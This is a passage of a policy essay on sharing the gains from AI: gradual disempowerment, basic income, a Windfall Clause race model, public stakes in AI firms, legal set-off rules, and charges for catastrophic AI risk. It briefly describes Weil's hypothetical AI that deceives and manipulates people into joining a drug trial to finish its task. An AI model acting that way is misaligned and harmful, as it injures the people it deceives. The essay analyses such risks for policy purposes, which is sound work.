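2. Wages shrink, so people have less to spend and companies have less reason to make what people want.
3. Governments collect more tax from AI profits and less from workers, so they gain less by educating citizens or keeping them content. Automated police and soldiers don't refuse orders, which makes protest easier to ignore.
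4. Companies that profit from AI spend some of the money on influencing laws and public opinion, and this makes it easier to replace still more people.
5. In the end people can no longer steer the economy or the state. They might not even be able to afford land and energy that AI businesses also want.

This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. In the milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich through investments or a basic income but have less and less say in what happens. In the severe version, they can't meet their basic needs. Even the milder version would be a catastrophe in the sense used here if the loss of control were permanent.

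Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, reach a similar conclusion by studying countries that depend on oil and minerals. They argue that powerful organisations invest in ordinary people because those people make them money and can threaten their hold on power. A government with an oil field can neglect schools and still pay its army. Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect on a larger scale, since AI won't run out and can also replace the army.

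Drago and Laine's own examples show that the curse isn't automatic. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned about $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. By 2010, deaths of young children had fallen from 159 per 1,000 births to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose work Drago and Laine use, think that autocrats build welfare states when they fear a revolt. Norway did better still without that threat, and its oil fund is now worth over $300,000 per citizen. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it still gets about 70% of its public revenue from other sources. It also needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals, and there is no example yet of how a government acts when it needs almost none of its people for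 taxes or work.

The forecast is therefore hard to test. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The numbers attached to them are personal guesses. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, puts the chance that people gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result at 50%. People haven't lost much leverage yet. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it would be much easier to resist while people still have jobs and can strike.

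If the theory is right, job loss and catastrophe share a cause in a stronger sense than before, but they still don't harm the same people in the same way. The insurance clerk loses her salary and, like everyone else, some of her influence. The retired teacher loses no salary, but her pension and vote depend on the government's willingness to respect them. Wage insurance could replace the clerk's salary without restoring either woman's influence.

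### Would a basic income restore people's leverage?

Making sure people can afford to live is one way to prevent the worst outcome. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from capable AI to widespread use, then to lost jobs, and finally to people being unable to pay for food and shelter. It treats meeting people's economic needs as part of managing the risk. On this path, a basic income is a safety measure as well as a welfare payment, because it lets people who lose their jobs still pay for those necessities.

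Redistribution doesn't give people back their leverage, though. People who live on a basic income have no work to withhold, so they can't stop a factory by striking as its workers can. They can still choose what to buy, which gives companies a reason to serve them, but only while the money arrives. Kulveit and colleagues think that redistribution by the state would shift the problem from the economy to politics. Governments that depend on taxing their citizens have to keep them reasonably cooperative. If citizens depended on government payments, the government would have economic power over them and could threaten to cut off a region that voted against it.

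This may be too gloomy about payments from the state. The teacher already lives on a public pension, pays little tax and is too old for the army, yet politicians are afraid to cut her pension because she and millions of other pensioners vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that elections stay honest partly because governments still need everyone else, including her working children. Nobody knows how much of her security comes from her vote and how much from other people's work. A basic income would deepen dependence, but the danger depends on whether elections would survive once the government no longer needed the voters.

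Drago and Laine argue that a country that taxed AI heavily to pay for a basic income might fall behind countries that didn't, so even a well-meaning government would feel pressure to keep payments low. They still want governments to prepare, and suggest either a public fund that owns part of highly automated companies and has to pay citizens a fixed percentage, or a constitutional duty to meet basic needs. Either would be harder to abolish than payments set in the yearly budget.

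Owning shares personally might be safer than relying on a fund, because no official has to approve each payment. In this respect Anthropic's proposed investment accounts are better than OpenAI's wealth fund. But a government that no longer needed its citizens could still confiscate their shares. Kulveit and colleagues also cite an argument by Beren Millidge that owning capital doesn't preserve power when an economy is changing fast. The English landed aristocracy had most of the wealth when the industrial revolution began, but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Someone with a few shares in today's AI companies might likewise stay comfortable while whoever owned the next generation of machines made the decisions.

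Shares of computing power could in principle do more. Drago and Laine hope that each person will eventually have AI that works on her behalf, using her judgement and knowledge, preferably on hardware she controls. It would earn her an income that the state would tax, so governments would again depend on their citizens for revenue. Altman's universal basic compute resembles this only if people use their shares instead of selling them. And if a share stays in a developer's data center, the developer can switch it off.

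Spreading powerful AI so widely would also make it easier for someone to build a weapon with it. Drago and Laine recognise this, and want governments to prepare defences such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and checking wastewater for new diseases. They oppose confining the technology to a few laboratories, which they consider the most likely way to bring on the intelligence curse. So sharing compute might reduce the danger of gradually losing control but increase the danger of an engineered pandemic, and without good defences the increase could easily outweigh the reduction.

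### A promise that makes a race less desperate

Sharing the gains could reduce the danger earlier, while companies are still competing to build the most capable AI. The Windfall Clause, under which companies would promise to give away part of any enormous profits, began mainly as a proposal about fairness. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, asked whether the promise would also make companies more careful. They added it to a model of an AI race that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016.

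Each company in the race chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster if it wins. Safety takes time, so each company's score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. A company gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* is *enmity*, or how bad it is to see a rival win, from 0 (as good as winning) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

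Suppose two companies know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and *e* is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, its rival can overtake it by choosing just under 0.4. Winning that way is worth almost 0.4 to the rival, while losing is worth 0.3 (half of 0.6), so the rival lowers its safety to win. If the leader chooses 0.4 instead, the rival has to go below 0.2 to win. Winning is then worth slightly less than 0.2 and losing is worth 0.2 (half of 0.4), so the rival gains nothing by overtaking. The leader therefore chooses 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

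The promise adds two variables. One is τ, the share of the prize that the winner gives away. The other, *g*, measures how bad it is for a company that the money goes to good causes, on the same scale as *e*. The donated part is worth the same to a company whether it wins or loses, so a larger donation leaves less to fight over. In the formula for safety, a smaller number replaces *e*:

*e* × (1 − τ) / (1 − τ*g*)

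The table continues the example with *g* at 0.4, so that a donated dollar is worth 60 cents to either company.

| Share of the prize pledged | Chance of avoiding disaster | Value of the race to the leader | Value to the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 5% | 41% | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 64% | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| 71.4% | 100% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The leader does best by pledging nearly three quarters of the prize, because it is then much more likely to survive to enjoy the rest. Companies can also gain from promising before they know who is ahead. In the main example that Bova and colleagues use, two companies benefit from pledging everything as long as *g* is no higher than about 0.4. They have even more reason to sign when there are more competitors or greater enmity, because the race without a promise is then more dangerous. Sharing on the scale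 of OpenAI's proposed stake would barely change how the companies behave (see the 5% row), although that stake isn't a pledge of this kind.

The result depends on several conditions that may not hold:

- The companies must value the causes that receive the money. If *g* is 1, the promise changes nothing, because it makes winning and losing worse in the same proportion. A Chinese developer might put *g* close to 1 if all the money went to Americans.
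- Every competitor has to sign. The promise takes effect only once all of them have, so a single holdout can stop it.
- A leader so far ahead that it can already afford full safety has nothing to gain by signing.
- The winner has to keep its word, though it may by then be powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

The model also assumes that companies know how dangerous their AI is and can make it safe by slowing down. A company that wrongly believed its system was harmless would have no reason to slow down, however much of the prize it had pledged to share. A promise to share profits would also do little to restrain governments racing for military power. So while the model is good evidence that sharing can make a race safer, it is weak evidence of how much safer sharing would make the current one.

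### When the government owns the company it regulates

A public stake in AI companies could have the opposite effect. Axios noted that if the US government held 5% of OpenAI, it would have a vested interest when deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model.

The government's holding in the chipmaker Intel is a recent precedent for such a stake, though not for the safety problem. The government became Intel's largest shareholder, with about 10%, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. Intel's shares had risen by nearly 400% by July 2026, according to Axios. The government can welcome that rise, because it wants a healthy Intel both as an owner and as a regulator. *The Shareholder's Brake* makes the same point about earlier stakes in banks, carmakers and oil fields. A solvent bank, for example, meets regulatory requirements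 and also serves its shareholders. With AI the two interests can diverge sharply, since the safest decision about a model may be never to release it.

A bigger public stake makes the government more tempted to allow a dangerous model, but also better able to prevent its release. If blocking a release cut OpenAI's value by a fifth, a 5% stake worth $42.6 billion would lose about $8.5 billion, or $25 per American. That probably wouldn't persuade many voters to accept a serious danger. The same fall across all the companies in Sanders's $7 trillion fund would cost $1.4 trillion, or over $4,000 per American, and people might well complain. But Sanders's fund would also give the public enough votes within a company to stop a release.

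*OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*, a blog post hostile to the offer, raises a concern about incentives but also gives a good reply to it. It points out that Britain collects a lot of tax from fossil fuels and has still promoted electric cars. Governments also tax cigarettes while controlling them tightly. The US government already has a larger financial interest in AI than a 5% stake would give it, because it taxes corporate profits at 21%.

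The comparison with tobacco is only partly reassuring. Doctors could count the smokers who died, and governments could tighten the rules over decades while still collecting the tax. An official deciding whether to block an AI model has no such record of harm, and blocking it could reduce the value of the state's shares the same day. A financial interest is likely to influence decisions most when the evidence is this uncertain. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* calls for institutional firewalls between the state's roles as shareholder and regulator. At a minimum, the people who decide on releases shouldn't manage the shares or answer to those who do.

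### The neighbours' fire doors

Sharing the gains from AI can change the risk of catastrophe as well as compensate people for bearing it. The same money can do both, but lowering the risk reduces the debt that would otherwise arise in future, while compensation settles a debt that is already owed.

Suppose a firm stores solvents next to a row of houses, and each neighbour has a one-in-10,000 chance every year of dying in a fire that starts there. If exposure to this risk creates a debt that money can settle, then at $10 million per expected death, the firm owes each neighbour $1,000 a year. The firm has paid nothing for five years, so it owes each neighbour $5,000. It now spends $2,000 per house on fire doors, which halve the risk.

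From then on, the firm's debt to each neighbour grows by $500 a year instead of $1,000. The doors are a good investment, since they pay for themselves in four years and may save someone's life. But they don't repay the $5,000 the firm already owes each neighbour for the past five years, because the people they protect aren't necessarily the people it owes. A man who lived there for all five years and moved away last week is still owed $5,000, but he will never use the doors. A woman who moves in next week will be safer because of them, though the firm owes her nothing for those years.

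If the firm instead sent everyone $5,000 and left the houses as they were, it would have paid what it owed for the past, but the neighbours would be in as much danger as before. By the end of the year, the firm would owe them another $1,000 each.

The firm might object that the doors are worth something to the neighbours who stayed. It can't count halving a danger it created as a gift, but the doors also protect the neighbours from fires that start in their own kitchens. The firm didn't owe them that extra protection, and they could agree to accept it as part of what it owes them for the past.

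A promise to donate profits would reduce the future risk debt to everyone alive if it made AI developers more careful, including the debt to people who never received any of the money. A basic income would do the same if it prevented people from losing control of their governments, even though its purpose was to replace wages. Neither would compensate people for the danger they had already faced.

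A payment can also increase the debt. OpenAI's stake would compensate each American for only a one-in-80,000 risk of death. If owning the stake made the government so lenient that the risk rose by more than that, Americans would lose more than they gained, and people in other countries would face the added risk without owning any of the stake.

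## How to stop one payment being counted against two debts

Suppose a public fund pays out $4 trillion a year from the profits of AI. Displaced workers have claims of $3 trillion a year, and people exposed to catastrophic risk have claims of $1.7 trillion. (All three figures are invented.) The official who runs the fund can truthfully tell one reporter that it is big enough to cover the workers' claims and tell another that it is big enough to cover the risk claims. But the claims total $4.7 trillion, so the fund is $0.7 trillion short, and her two answers count that much money twice.

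If the fund paid the workers in full, it would have $1 trillion left, or about 59 cents for each dollar owed for the risk. If it paid every claim in the same proportion, everyone would get 85 cents on the dollar. Either choice might be defensible, but the official couldn't honestly report both debts as settled.

Raising the fund to $4.7 trillion would cover the total owed, but equal payments to every adult would still underpay displaced workers and overpay everyone else. Suppose 50 million workers are each owed the $60,000 a year they have lost, and all 267 million American adults, including those workers, are each owed about $6,400 for the risk. An equal payment would be about $17,600. A surgeon with a secure job would get nearly three times what she was owed, while a displaced clerk, who was owed about $66,400, would be $48,800 short.

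### Two debts with one payer, and one loss with two

Courts have old rules for a debtor who owes several debts to the same creditor. Suppose a man owes his landlady $3,000 in rent and $1,700 for a car she sold him, and he sends her $3,000. Under English and American law, he can say which debt the money is for when he pays. If he doesn't, she can choose, and if neither of them does, a court decides. But once he has told her the money is for the rent, he can't say a month later that it was for the car.

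Developers who present a dividend as help for displaced workers have said which debt it pays, much as a debtor does by saying "this is the rent". If they also want the dividend to count as compensation for catastrophic risk, they should increase it by the amount meant for the risk and state that amount in advance.

*Set-off* means reducing what is owed on one claim by the value of something already paid. The best-known American dispute about it concerns a loss that two different people might pay for. A steamship hit and sank a schooner on Lake Huron. The schooner's insurer paid its owners, and the steamship's owner argued that he owed them nothing. In 1854 the US Supreme Court disagreed. Most commentators trace the *collateral source rule* to that case, according to *The Collateral Source Rule and State-Provided Special Education and Therapy* (1997). Under this rule, a wrongdoer gets credit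 for what he pays towards the injury, or what somebody pays on his behalf, but not for benefits the victim receives from other sources.

In *DeGraff Spear v. The Univ. of Vt. Med. Ctr*, a Vermont judge applied both halves of the rule to a patient's malpractice suit against a hospital (Toor, 2020). Medicare and a military insurance plan had paid part of the patient's bills, and the hospital had written off another $293,112 that Medicare didn't allow it to collect. The judge refused to subtract the government's payments from any damages, but she did subtract the write-off, because the hospital had given up that money itself. She reasoned that if someone suffers a $1,000 loss and a third party gives him $750, the wrongdoer should still pay $1,000, because a windfall should go to the victim rather than the wrongdoer. She relied partly on an earlier Vermont case in which a dealer had to compensate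 farmers in full for selling them diseased cattle, even though the state and federal governments had covered some of their losses.

Critics of the collateral source rule object that the victim may be paid twice, and many states have changed the rule for that reason, as Justia's *Offsetting Payments from Collateral Sources* describes. A neater solution is to let whoever first helped the victim recover the money from the damages. In a 1970 California case, a driver sued a public bus operator, and his medical plan required him to refund its payments out of his award. The state's Supreme Court upheld the collateral source rule, so the bus operator paid for the whole loss and the driver kept only one payment for it.

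### When taxpayers fund the basic income

American courts generally treat welfare payments as a collateral source, which means they don't reduce the damages a defendant owes. If an AI system poisoned a town's water supply and the residents sued the developer, the developer probably couldn't deduct their basic income from the damages, except perhaps in states that have changed the rule. No court has recognised a debt for mere exposure to catastrophic AI risk, so the rule applies to the risk debt only by analogy. The analogy is a good one, because money that taxpayers give to everyone isn't payment by the developer for the danger it created.

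The developer might reply that it pays taxes too. The law professor Richard Maxwell, who considered this argument long before it was applied to AI, thought a wrongdoer provides tax-funded benefits only "in the most indirect sense". His answer is convincing for general taxation, but less so for a tax only on AI companies. Even then, each company could claim credit only for its own share. If one developer paid 2% of the tax that funded a $12,000 basic income, at most $240 of each person's payment would have come from that developer.

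Congress would also have to say what the tax was for. In 1998 the big American tobacco companies agreed to pay the states about $206 billion over 25 years. The agreement ended the states' own claims for the cost of treating smokers, but individual smokers could still sue.

Compensation funded by taxes is also paid partly by the people at risk. A retired teacher who receives $12,000 and pays $5,000 more in income tax has financed part of her own compensation. To pay people quickly without leaving the public to cover the cost, the government could pay the compensation itself and then bill the developers, much as the Californian medical plan got its money back.

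### What New Zealand merged, and what it gave up

Legislators can merge claims deliberately, and New Zealand is the best evidence that this works. Injured New Zealanders once had to sue and prove that someone was at fault, and administration took more than 40% of the money in the system. In 1966 the government asked a judge, Owen Woodhouse, to lead a royal commission, which proposed that the state insure everyone against injury 24 hours a day, regardless of fault, and that people give up the right to sue in return. Both main parties supported the plan, and Parliament adopted it in the Accident Compensation Act of 1972, according to Te Ara, the country's online encyclopedia. The scheme began in April 1974, funded by taxes and by levies on employers, the self-employed and vehicle owners.

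Miller explains in *No-Fault in New Zealand* that one law now covers people hurt on the road, at home, at work or in hospital. Before that law, they might have sued a driver, an employer or a surgeon, under different rules and with very different chances of success.

New Zealanders gave up a good deal for this scheme, which replaces 80% of lost earnings, up to a limit. A clerk who earned $60,000 would get $48,000, whereas a successful lawsuit might have replaced all her earnings and paid her for her pain as well. She also lost the chance to have a court rule that somebody was at fault, and careless firms lost one reason to be careful. According to Mondaq's *High Court Reaffirms New Zealand's Stance on Suing for Personal Injury*, courts kept the power to award exemplary damages, which punish outrageous conduct, so even New Zealand kept punishment separate from compensation.

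The scheme also created a new unfairness, because a builder who loses a leg in a fall is much better off than one who loses a leg to diabetes. Woodhouse hoped to extend the scheme to illness, but later attempts failed. The University of Auckland's *Our research group* notes that no other country has adopted it in full, although it is much admired.

Congress would find it harder than New Zealand did to replace every claim with one fund, because New Zealand's claims were all for bodily injury. Even that fund pays each person according to how badly she is hurt, and it pays nothing to someone who was endangered but unhurt. An AI fund would have to combine lost wages with a danger that has injured nobody. New Zealand's Parliament was also trading away the rights of people who could vote it out, while Congress has no such authority over a farmer in Indonesia who faces the same AI risk as any American.

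Most importantly, New Zealanders got a guaranteed benefit in exchange for the right they lost. By contrast, Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) describes an Illinois bill that OpenAI supported in April 2026. The bill would limit lawsuits over disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or destroyed $1 billion in property. The limit would apply if the developer hadn't acted intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety reports. Those reports may be useful, but they don't compensate victims or their families.

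### Climate money and the word "additional"

Climate finance shows what happens when nobody settles the accounting first. In the 1992 UN climate convention, rich countries promised poorer ones "new and additional" money, meaning money on top of ordinary development aid, but governments never agreed on a definition. Some have counted anything they newly approved in a given year, while others have counted only what exceeded the UN target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid.

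Suppose a government gives $10 billion a year in aid, including $1 billion for irrigation. The next year it reports the irrigation money as climate finance. Its reported climate finance rises by $1 billion and its aid budget is still $10 billion, but farmers receive no more money than before.

Rich countries have done something like this with climate finance. In 2009 they promised developing countries $100 billion a year by 2020, and by the OECD's count they first reached it in 2022, with $115.9 billion. The charity CARE judged in 2023 that only about 7% of the public climate finance reported for 2011 to 2020 was additional to the target of giving 0.7% of national income as aid. Oxfam put the real value of the $83.3 billion reported for 2020 at no more than $24.5 billion, partly because donors had counted loans at face value. Both charities campaign for more aid and chose strict tests, but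 Britain's official aid watchdog found similar problems. It reported in 2024 that the government had moved about £1.7 billion closer to its £11.6 billion climate promise by changing what it counted, for instance by including a fixed share of humanitarian aid to the most vulnerable countries.

Climate policy does better at separating help for workers from payment for damage. The European Union's Just Transition Fund has €17.5 billion (at 2018 prices) for 2021 to 2027, to retrain workers and attract new employers in regions giving up coal and other dirty industries. The UN's loss-and-damage fund helps poorer countries hit by floods, storms and rising seas. Governments had pledged roughly $800 million to it by late 2025, while a widely cited estimate puts such losses in developing countries at $290 billion to $580 billion a year by 2030. Europe could not reasonably claim that retraining a Polish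 miner had compensated a Pakistani farmer for flooded fields.

Donors can still combine the two kinds of spending in their totals. In 2021 rich donors offered South Africa $8.5 billion, mostly in loans, to help it move away from coal, and they can report the public part of that money as climate finance. A donor that publishes only one climate figure can therefore look generous while giving almost nothing for climate damage.

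Putting a payment in a separate account doesn't make it compensation either. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, they stated, at rich countries' insistence, that its article on loss and damage provides no basis for liability or compensation. Rich countries may now pay into the loss-and-damage fund, but they don't accept that they are repaying a debt.

Congress could easily take money it had already promised for unemployment benefits and announce it again as compensation for catastrophic AI risk. To prevent this, it would have to set a baseline of existing commitments before any money moved, and publish the recipient, amount and claim for every payment. An auditor could then reject any dollar counted toward both claims.

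### Payments for the risk alone

Several researchers have designed charges for catastrophic AI risk that have nothing to do with jobs. These charges differ most in when the developer pays and who gets the money.

| Charge | When the developer pays | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|
| Extra damages for near misses | After a smaller accident that could have been far worse | The people hurt in that accident |
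| Compulsory insurance | A premium every year | Victims of a disaster, if there is one |
| Government risk fee | Before training a model | Mostly safety researchers |
| "Apocalypse insurance" | Before creating the risk | Everyone exposed |

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, proposed the extra damages. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial, can't find enough volunteers and manipulates people into taking part. Some of them suffer terrible side effects and sue. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries. Weil would add *punitive damages*, a sum beyond the victim's loss, because a system that deceives people to finish a task might next time cause far more harm than anyone could pay for.

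A jury would set the amount by multiplying the probability of each possible catastrophe by the harm it would do. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil describes a system that could have killed a million people, with a probability of 0.01%, or everyone on Earth, with a probability of 0.0001%. At $10 million a life, the first risk comes to $1 billion and the second to $80 billion. Weil would spread the total over the lawsuits such systems are likely to produce, putting most of it on accidents whose prevention would also have made the catastrophe less likely.

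The method depends on having many near misses. Weil says liability insurance is limited to about $10 billion. If courts could collect that much each time, and there were 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, the damages could cover a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. With only ten near misses, they could cover $100 billion, or about 10,000 deaths. Weil also concedes, in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, that developers might learn to eliminate small, embarrassing accidents without doing much to prevent a catastrophe. Current US law is another obstacle, because it generally reserves punitive damages for malice or recklessness and limits how far they can exceed ordinary damages.

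His proposal is much better at making developers careful than at repaying people. The volunteers in the drug trial would collect damages for a danger to eight billion others, who would get nothing.

Insurance addresses a different problem, that of developers being unable to pay for a disaster that bankrupts them. The Future of Life Institute's model bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), would make developers of the most powerful models liable for catastrophes even if they had not been careless. It uses nearly the same thresholds as the Illinois bill, but for the opposite purpose. Even with that liability in place, victims who sued a bankrupt developer would recover little.

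In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) would therefore require the few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, which would pay for 200 deaths at $10 million a life. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the idea, but he is frank about the difficulties. Insurers told him they might charge 6% to 10% of the sum insured each year for a few hundred million dollars of cover, and he doubts that they would offer much more than $500 million. He would encourage the developers to set up a jointly owned insurer and forbid them to insure themselves through their own subsidiaries.

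For anything bigger, the government would be the last insurer, as it is for American nuclear power. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), ordinary insurers cover about the first $500 million of a nuclear accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. The paper suggests a similar arrangement for AI, and CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* also recommends that Congress prepare one.

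Insurers have no record of past AI catastrophes, so they would set the premium using tests of the model, its computing power and how customers use it. The main objection is that the premium would not fully reflect the worst risks. An insurer that would go bankrupt in a $10 trillion disaster loses no more in a $20 trillion one, so it has no reason to charge for the difference. Weil (2026) favours compulsory insurance in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* but accepts this limit. Insurance also pays only after a disaster, so people who lived through the danger unharmed would receive nothing.

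The government could charge for those worst risks directly. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a compulsory fee for each large training run. Officials would estimate how bad various disasters would be, and experts, surveyed regularly, would estimate how likely they are. If the experts gave a one-in-10,000 chance to a disaster costing $5 trillion, for example, a fee that matched the risk would be $500 million.

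Developers would take part in the survey because they know the most about their models, though they would want the answer to be low. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own estimate when calculating its fee. He would also reward answers that are more common than the participants predicted, a method designed to make honesty the best strategy as long as most other people are honest. This can get experts to reveal their beliefs about AI risk, but those beliefs differ widely and may still be wrong.

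Trout would spend much of the money on safety research, with the largest government top-ups going to projects that several developers chose to support. That may well be the best use of the money. The research would reduce the danger to everybody, but it wouldn't compensate anyone for the danger they had already faced.

Only the last proposal would pay the people at risk. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI, calls it "apocalypse insurance". Ordinary insurance against an event that kills everyone would be nearly free, since the insurer would never have to pay. Soares therefore argues that developers should pay each person now for permission to put their life at risk. He compares this to charging airlines a tiny sum for the chance that a plane will fall on your house. The price would be whatever people would accept,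 and it would fall if the developer behaved more safely.

The compensation owed for AI risk depends heavily on what one counts. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experienced forecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while experts put it at 3%. Using the forecasters' figure, valuing the world at twenty times its yearly output and spreading the charge over 77 years gives about $100 billion a year, or roughly $12 per person. Valuing each life at $10 million instead gives $38,000 per American, or about $490 a year over the same period. If the risk is large enough, people may not accept any sum.

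Soares doesn't expect any government to adopt his scheme. He wants states to halt the most advanced AI development, and he uses the idea of a price mainly to argue that developers are taking something they haven't paid for. But his scheme describes the risk debt better than the other three do, because it would pay everyone exposed, in proportion to the danger, before any catastrophe happened.

Soares's proposal also has a loophole, because it would let developers borrow against their future success. A company that expected to own a tenth of everything a superintelligent AI produced could offer to keep only 9%, and say that the 1% it gave up was worth far more than any premium. That might be true, but nobody would have received anything, and the danger would be just as great. The company could then offer the same 1% to displaced workers.
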